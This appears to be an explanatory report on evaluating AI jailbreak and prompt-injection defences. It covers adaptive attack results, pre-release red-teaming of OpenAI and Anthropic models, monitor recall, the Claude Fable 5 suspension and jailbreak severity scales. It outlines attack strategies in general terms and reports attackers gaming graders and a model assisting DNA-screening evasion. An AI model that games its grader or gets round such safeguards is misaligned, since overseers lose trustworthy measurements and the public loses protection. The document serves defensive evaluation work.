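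Four more defences are filters that try to detect attacks. The search attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The remaining two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on information hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel's reported miss rate was close to zero, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case. The search attacker succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when it knew the design.

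The attack on Data Sentinel also shows that stopping a test early can make a weak defence look strong. The attacker's scores stayed low at first, then rose sharply after it found a few attempts that partly worked.

The table compares fixed attacks with the search attacker on two models, using prompt-injection tasks from a benchmark called AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
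|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so they couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. The search attacker sometimes succeeded, and Spotlighting and PIGuard cut its success rate by about a third. PIGuard was the strongest defence on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

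### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare the search attacker with people on 29 combinations of task, model and defence, all involving prompt injection. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all 29.

The comparison was uneven because hundreds of people could try each task, while the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 tasks, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. A single automated run was therefore roughly as good as a skilled contestant, but no substitute for hundreds of people. In Scale AI's multi-turn tests, described earlier, people also outperformed automated attacks.

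The contest also shows that a defence's average result can be far from its worst case. In one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place. MELON apparently stopped nearly all the attempts that would otherwise have worked, which is useful against casual attackers, but some still succeeded.

### Other fixed and adaptive comparisons

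The gap isn't always so large. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested representative prompt-injection defences with fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points.

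Even these gaps may overstate the difference between adaptive and fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so the researchers ran them on only 40 cases, which they call a "vulnerable subset", and ran the fixed attacks on 420. If the 40 were easier to attack than average, some of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack aimed at a layered defence succeeded on 71% of requests, while a leading earlier attack succeeded on none. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) retested a jailbreak detector for which a 0% attack success rate had been reported in some settings, and its adaptive attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average.

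*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) comes close to isolating how much it helps a tester to know the defence. It compares selecting attacks by the risk from the model alone with selecting them by the risk that remains once the defence is in place. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second method raised the remaining risk from 0.57 to 0.87 on Gemma 3 and from 0.48 to 0.64 on Gemma 4. It made almost no difference on Qwen 3.8, where the risk stayed below 0.05 with either method.

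Some defences have also held up under adaptive testing. He, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a varied set of attacks, and none of their six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. Derya and Sunar designed a replacement for the detector they had broken. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation, even though the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. These results are promising, but both teams tested their own defences, and outsiders may find attacks they missed.

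### When adapting doesn't help

Google DeepMind got a different result when it tested monitors for Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker model up to ten attempts at each of 100 requests. After each attempt, it received feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had given harmful help. They repeated this process 20 times per request.

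They compared the results with a much simpler method, repeating the first step without any feedback. They estimated its success rate by putting the share of successful first attempts into the formula for repeated attempts. If four of the 20 succeeded, for example, ten repetitions would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Across the 100 requests, repeating the first step did better than adapting for every number of attempts above one. The formula gives zero for any request with no successful first attempts, even if a later repetition would have worked, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the adaptive attacker.

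The researchers then used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised its success rate on the first attempt from 20% to 26%, but repetition still worked better than adaptation. When they also showed the attacker successes and failures from other runs, adaptation worked better, but by a negligible margin.

The monitors were still vulnerable. The one that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 2.4% of harmful requests that used existing jailbreaks, but 42.5% of those that the attacker model had newly rewritten. Neither set was in its training data. The new attacks therefore exposed a serious weakness that was mostly hidden in tests with the old ones, even though revising the new attacks over several steps added nothing. The researchers conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

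The finding probably reflects how well this attacker used feedback, since using the target's replies did help the attackers tested by Wallace and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues. An attacker that hasn't learned to use feedback may keep revising a bad idea when starting again might produce a better one.

Some fixed attacks also succeed more often than adaptive ones. He, Wen and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models without extra defences. Eight fixed templates from CodeAttack succeeded on 90.7% of HarmBench requests on average, compared with 70.3% for TAP and 60.8% for PAIR, which could each send up to 100 messages. TAP and PAIR used a small attacker model with 7 billion parameters, so a better attacker model might have closed the gap. Still, a tester who runs a weak adaptive attack may learn less than one who replays a good fixed attack, and should at least check that adapting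 works better than repetition for the same number of messages.

### Unrealistic access and budgets

The main objection to adaptive tests is that the testers have advantages real attackers lack. The reinforcement-learning attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* had the designers' explanation of each defence and made 160 attempts per request in its 32 sessions. In tests of the filters, the search attacker could see each filter's confidence score for whether it had found an attack. A person with an ordinary account would see neither the explanations nor the scores, and might be banned long before the 160th attempt.

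Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to find out whether the defences could be broken, and left the question of cost to later research. Their approach follows the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take an impossible amount of computation, but they don't think a few days on rented chips is enough to qualify.

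Their results also suggest that the extra access often wasn't necessary. The contestants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. MELON failed most of the time even against an attacker that knew nothing about it. For the defences in the table, the search attacker's successful runs took a median of 14 to 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out failed runs, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect, but they are far below the limit of 800 queries.

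Dozens of failed attempts could still get an attacker banned from a product with account monitoring, as UK AISI suggested about its own tests. An adaptive test without account bans is good evidence of whether a classifier or model can resist a determined attacker, but weaker evidence of how many people will succeed against the whole product.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that success rates don't show how much effort an attack takes. If one model complies on the first attempt and another refuses nine times before complying on the tenth, attacks on both have a 100% success rate within ten attempts. In computer security, the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor, and a defence can be worthwhile because it makes an attack take more effort than it is worth.

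Researchers measured the effort of an attack by adding up the computation used by the target, the attacker and the grader. One of their measures is the average computation per request at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was about 400 trillion operations for GCG, 39 trillion for PAIR and 23 trillion for a set of simple templates. Within ten steps, the templates succeeded on 94% of requests and GCG on 73%. A tester who used only GCG would have overestimated the computation needed to break this model by a factor of more than 17.

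The choice of attack can also change the conclusion about a defence. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to the largest multiplied the effort needed for GCG by 20, but the effort needed for the templates by only 2.8. An attacker would use the templates, so the 20-fold increase provides little protection.

Outsiders can't measure how much computation a closed model uses, so He, Wen and colleagues measure an attack's budget in messages to the target, which developers also limit. The budget can change which attack ranks higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N with five messages per request (60.5% to 43.5%), but a lower one with 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). They therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against budget.

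*TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn testing, reduces the curve to a single cost:

cost per success = average effort per request / success rate

Suppose an attacker sends an average of 12 messages per request and succeeds on 40% of requests. Each success then takes an average of 30 messages. If the same attack on the undefended model takes three messages per success, the defence has increased the number of messages needed tenfold. This ratio is easy to understand, but the average can hide a few requests that still take very few messages to jailbreak. Effort can also be measured in dollars, as in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out attacks that adapt to the live target.

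### Comparing adaptive results

An adaptive tester uses a different attack against each defence, so the scores are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues also used different benchmarks for different defences, and they caution against ranking the defences by their results. For example, the 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 71% for PIGuard come from different attacks on different benchmarks.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Researchers make mistakes with jailbreaks that are similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Testers can meet the first condition by fixing the harmful requests, the definition of success, the attacker's access and the budget.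 The attack prompts can then differ between defences, because testers are comparing what the same attacker can achieve against each one.

The accuracy condition is harder to meet because an adaptive attacker can also adapt to the grader. Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to score highly against StruQ by repeating a string many times, which exploited a known tendency of language models and revealed little about the defence. Kramár and colleagues' automated search sometimes wrote prompts long enough to crash the server, because the scoring system counted a missing reply as a success. They changed the scoring to count missing replies as failures. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

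Fixed test suites avoid some of these problems by not adapting their attacks to the model being tested. The rules of *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* exclude any model that helped to create or optimise the attacks, because those attacks would be unfairly strong against it. One system in the first release should have been excluded under this rule, but the effect was too small to change its grade. The rule is sensible for a ranking, but it means the scores measure how well models resist attacks designed for other models.

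A developer may not need a ranking to test the claim that a defence stops all serious attacks, because one confirmed success by any such attack disproves it.

### Holding out whole families of attack

Adaptive testing takes a lot of work, so some researchers use an easier check on whether a defence works beyond its training examples. They divide the attacks into families, train the defence on all but one, and test it on the one they left out. They repeat this for each family.

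Holding out attacks is a stricter test than holding out harmful requests. If a detector was trained on Base64 requests about weapons, testing it on Base64 requests about fraud shows whether it can recognise a new topic, but not a new disguise. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images, separates attacks by date. Its researchers built their defence in May 2026 and added four attacks from the literature in July. This stopped them from picking convenient attacks to hold out, but all four used images while most of the earlier ones used text, so they couldn't fully separate the effects of newness and format.

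It can be hard to know whether a family is really new to a defence. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which applies the method to attacks on websites, points out that descriptions of the held-out family may be in a model's pretraining data, which developers don't fully document. A jailbreak monitor built on a large language model has the same problem, since descriptions of most published jailbreaks are online.

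A defence can also pass this test without facing anyone who is trying to beat it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers a related problem, in which users trick a model into revealing the developer's hidden instructions. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families held out of its training, with no false alarms. That is strong evidence that AdvGuard hadn't merely memorised its training examples. But the four held-out families came from existing attack methods, and an attacker who knew about AdvGuard could design a new method to evade it.

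## What testing before release has caught

Some developers now give adaptive testers weeks of access before a release and publish part of what they find. Readers of these accounts need to distinguish three claims: that a tester found a jailbreak, that the developer fixed it, and that the developer blocked the whole class of similar jailbreaks. Suppose a tester gets the detective-novel model to name the murderer in a letter from the retired detective. That one answer proves the jailbreak exists. The publisher then trains the model to refuse the request for the letter. A request for a diary entry or an obituary might still work, and the tester has to start a new search to find out.

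### The GPT-5.6 tests

The fullest public record of such testing is the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may make hundreds of tool calls, to score the universal jailbreaks from its 700,000-hour automated search. To score well, a jailbreak had to keep working throughout a task and leave the model capable of finishing it.

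With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% with no jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. The safeguards therefore stopped about seven in eight of the tasks the attacker could otherwise have completed. After OpenAI added further mitigations, the jailbreak's success rate fell to 0%.

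This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that jailbreak. It is much weaker evidence about the wider class of jailbreaks, because the search had tuned the attack to the old safeguards. It would be more informative to run a new search against the final version, with a similar amount of computing time, and report the best attack it finds.

The four private red-teaming organisations started work on 3 June, five weeks before the launch. Many of their testers had attacked earlier OpenAI models and knew the company's policies and safeguards. They combined automated methods with attacks by human experts. If an attack produced prohibited output on several examples, OpenAI provisionally counted it as universal and then tried it on longer tests such as CyberGym.

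OpenAI says it mitigated all of these teams' findings before launch. It doesn't say how many findings there were, how long each took to find or how many the teams had in common, so outsiders can't use capture–recapture to estimate how many problems the teams missed.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to each set of findings. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round before the launch, often within hours. Some of them let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public benchmarks of offensive security.

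By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. But each later round of testing also tested whether the earlier fixes had dealt with the wider weakness, and each time UK AISI found another jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't describe the attacks, so they may not all have belonged to one class. But UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that the fixes didn't address the whole weakness.

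It would be useful to know how many hours each round took. If UK AISI needed three hours in the first round and 30 in the last, the fixes were making attacks take longer, even though none of them had stopped the whole class of attacks. If it needed three hours every time, the fixes were doing very little against a skilled attacker.

A handful of experts did well against safeguards that had been hard to beat with a huge automated search. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI gives no CyberGym success rate for UK AISI's jailbreaks. But if a developer had relied on the automated search alone, the best attack they knew of at launch would have had a 0% success rate.

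### What grey-box access changes

All of these outside testers had grey-box access to the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, and UK AISI also had the exact wording of the policy the monitor applied. OpenAI points out that real attackers wouldn't have this feedback.

The classifier labels can save a lot of work, because a tester who knows which layer stopped an attack can change the part that failed and keep the rest. This is a bit like opening a lock with three ten-digit dials, which may take 1,000 tries, but no more than 30 if each dial clicks at the right digit.

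The testers' hours are therefore not a forecast of how long the safeguards will last after release. But the access also helps testers find weaknesses early enough for OpenAI to fix them before launch. If a black-box test had found nothing in five weeks, the results in the system card would have looked better, but more jailbreaks would have remained in the released product.

Testers' advantage over real attackers may also be smaller than it looks. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people broke defences without being told which one they faced. Real attackers can also keep trying for as long as the model stays online.

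### What the monitors caught

OpenAI also measured its monitors' recall, the share of harmful examples they flag. The examples came from difficult cases in real traffic, conversations found by the company's investigators, and synthetic conversations covering behaviour that hadn't appeared in real traffic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples.

| Area | Prompt | Response | Overall |
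|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure in each row is higher than the other two, so OpenAI apparently counts an example as caught if the monitors flag either the prompt or the response. If so, the two checks tend to miss the same examples. If checks with these miss rates were independent, about 1% of the biology examples and 5% of the cybersecurity ones would get past both, but the actual figures are 5.2% and 19.4%. In cybersecurity, also checking the prompt caught only about one in 25 of the examples that the response check had missed.

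OpenAI measured the 80.6% recall on hard examples, and the model may still refuse a request that the monitors miss, or OpenAI may ban the account, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of real cyberattacks get through. It also doesn't count false alarms. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models, and it acknowledges that they also hinder honest users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

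Recall on a fixed set of examples also does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. Suppose a cyberattack takes five harmful steps and the monitors miss each one 19.4% of the time. If the misses were independent, all five steps would get through only 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak that hides the first step from the monitors will probably hide the other four too, so the chance of missing all five could be close to the chance of missing one.

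In a more adversarial test, OpenAI gave red-teamers six tasks that stood in for creating novel biological threats, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI describes this as an early result and is still adding scenarios.

OpenAI's tests showed that the chat model's own refusals had got slightly worse. Without the monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe responses to 5.7% of the most severe biology requests, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5. Over the same period, the share of harmless biology requests that the model refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI released the model despite the increase in unsafe responses, relying on the other layers.

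### Measuring safety in hours of expert work

UK AISI has found a way past every system it has tested, so it also measures how much work that takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The later model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

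An attacker who would give up after an hour could have jailbroken the first model but probably not the second. The improvement may be larger than measured, because the testers had six more months of practice when they attacked the second model.

But the figure compares only two models and doesn't establish a trend of 40-fold improvement every six months. If the second model took five hours to jailbreak, another 40-fold increase would bring the time to 200 hours, or five working weeks. UK AISI says its experts needed only six hours of work to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests on GPT-5.5, though this time isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because the type of request and the testers' access may have differed.

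*Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that safeguards vary in strength between models. The 40-fold figure describes the best-protected models in the areas their developers guard most closely, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to jailbreak another company's model, or to get one of these models to help with fraud.

OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI reported a jailbreak. It then gave UK AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem in that version prevented the testers from verifying that the final safeguards worked. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the jailbreak was fixed. The configuration problem was probably an ordinary engineering mistake, but a retest just before launch leaves little time to correct such mistakes.

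### Thousands of hours from the public

Anthropic has run larger trials with less privileged attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model turns the list into many example conversations, in many styles and languages, which Anthropic uses to train two classifiers. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's response as it appears. When a new threat emerges, Anthropic can amend the constitution and generate new training examples.

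In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype over two months. Anthropic gave them ten prohibited questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten in detail. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, an increase that was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

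For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the new version. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The two trials are too small to show that Anthropic traded away security for fewer refusals. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours in the first trial is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, participants in the second trial would have found between three and four. They found one, so the prototype may have been no stronger than its replacement.

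Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. By the same reasoning, that result is compatible with an average rate of about one every 330 hours.

Such calculations treat every hour as equally productive, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Many participants in a public contest are beginners, some repeat each other's ideas, and most stop after a few evenings. A few hours from an experienced team with grey-box access may be a harder test than hundreds of hours from the public, although the public will sometimes try things the experts wouldn't.

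### The models of November 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its next model after GPT-5.6, refused 91.5% of requests by itself in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depended on the classifiers around it to block the other 41%.

The improvement didn't carry over automatically to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with the models on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the safety reports of major models, quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". He credits OpenAI with saying so plainly but describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

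Outside testers caught a related weakness in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model, including one with the biological classifiers turned off. In one test, SecureBio asked for help getting dangerous DNA sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request at this stage, even without classifiers, but the new one refused 2.1%.

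In some cases, the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then helped with the evasion. SecureBio considers this less directly risky, but a user could still apply the advice to a dangerous sequence.

SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. By 6 November, OpenAI had supplied updated versions, and the one with the classifiers off refused all the requests. The product went on sale 11 days after that.

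A test of the complete product would have missed this, because every version with the production safeguards refused 100% of the requests. Without the classifiers, the model rarely refused, so anyone who got past them with a jailbreak, or had permission to work without them, would have met almost no refusals.

The episode also supports using fixed tests. SecureBio could see at once that something had changed because it had given earlier models the same test. The 100% result after the update shows that OpenAI restored refusals on those requests, but SecureBio would need new requests to test whether the model also refuses similar ones.

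Some outside testing of these models doesn't address jailbreaks. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, successfully attacked a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. The result indicates what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak that preserved the model's abilities, but not how hard such a jailbreak would be to find.

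Anthropic's main change in November was to block fewer requests. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has the stricter safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

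The fall in the number of blocked requests doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 stops as many attacks as Fable 5.1. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them from attackers. Fable 5.2 would block about 450, which could include all 50 if Anthropic had removed only false alarms, or just 20 of them. To tell the difference, Anthropic could give equally skilled testers the same number of hours on each version and publish how many jailbreaks they found, how serious those were and how long the first one took.

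## What was found after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model, apparently because of a reported way around its safeguards.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

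Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of Amazon's report, the government used its export-control powers on 12 June to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

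Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the classifier has increased the number of harmless requests blocked during routine coding and debugging.

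Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which had a lot at stake. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order. The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic says it understood the national security concern to be a jailbreak, but that the letter gave no details.

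Anthropic also supplied the description of Amazon's findings and the 99% figure. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### A miss or a dispute over what counts

A jailbreak of Fable 5 would understandably alarm a government. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards are supposed to keep users from accessing those abilities.

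Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique hadn't unlocked those abilities. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. On this view, the testers had searched for universal jailbreaks and hadn't missed one, since Amazon's jailbreak was minor and reached only the safety margin.

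Some outsiders agreed. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the jailbreak minor at most, though Techzine admits it knows very little about the specifics.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about whether the technique could give them something new, because the comparison Anthropic describes covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. Testing that would require trying the technique on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 can find.

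The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should block. Anthropic rates finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and the classifiers sometimes allow it. It rates developing exploits as high-risk and expects to block it, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. A short demonstration may not count as exploit development to Anthropic, but a tester who had obtained one before the launch would have had good reason to report it.

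The most likely explanation is that a safeguard partly failed and that this did little harm. If so, the testers missed something, but it was much less serious than the government's response implied. They had found no universal jailbreak, but that did not rule out a narrow or minor one.

Anthropic's argument is also a reason to doubt how much the new classifier achieved. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes that request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the main effect may therefore be that a different model finds them. The classifier would be more valuable if the technique also worked on harder targets.

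### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

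| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

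The sum of the four scores determines the initial level, and jailbreaks with the highest totals are rated CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. A rater can't lower the level but can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon.

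One of Anthropic's published examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then, so the jailbreak would have been serious at that time. Today the same behavior from the model scores CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

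By this rule, Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0 if the answers in its report are typical of what the technique can obtain. If it also works on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find, the capability gain is above zero and the other three axes count. Testers could settle this by experiment instead of arguing about whether something is "really" a jailbreak.

The rule makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. But a CJS score is a poor measure of whether safeguards worked, because a jailbreak that bypasses them completely can score zero. The score also depends on other companies' products. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can get the same help there, so jailbreaks of the well-guarded model are rated less severe even though that model hasn't changed.

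A developer rating jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to score them low. The ban on lowering a level helps only after someone has chosen the four initial scores, where most of the disagreement can arise.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, an industry-wide scale. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it is meant to give developers a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards and to decide which weaknesses need attention. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

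Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the framework to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The framework has four ratings, each from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers only cybersecurity, so developers still lack a shared scale for jailbreaks that obtain help with biological weapons.

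### The same attacks on four companies' models

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on already released models from four companies, whereas developers mostly compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying prompts, because they expected developers to have patched the well-known ones.

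Each attack starts with one of 23 core strategies for presenting the request. In the detective-novel example, the tester might ask the model to complete an unfinished study guide. The toolkit can then add techniques such as a persona or a false claim of authority, encode the text to disguise it, and send a prewritten follow-up message. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations.

Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer across five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Combinations that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half moved on to the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of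 the full set in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. Grok 4.5 was weakest in cybersecurity, where FAR.AI's summary of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at $24.

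More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with about one in 16 random ones. But the expert-guided and random searches found much the same weak points, and their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of area and vulnerable model. A developer could therefore use random search to learn where its safeguards are weakest and reserve the experts' time for those areas.

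Unlike failures that nobody could have tested for, these came from attacks that used known techniques and didn't adapt to the model. A developer could have run similar attacks before release for a modest sum. Outsiders can't tell from the results whether the developers of Grok and Gemini missed these weaknesses or knew about them and released the models anyway.

With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, so a test limited to biology would have shown only the improvement.

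### How much the clean results show

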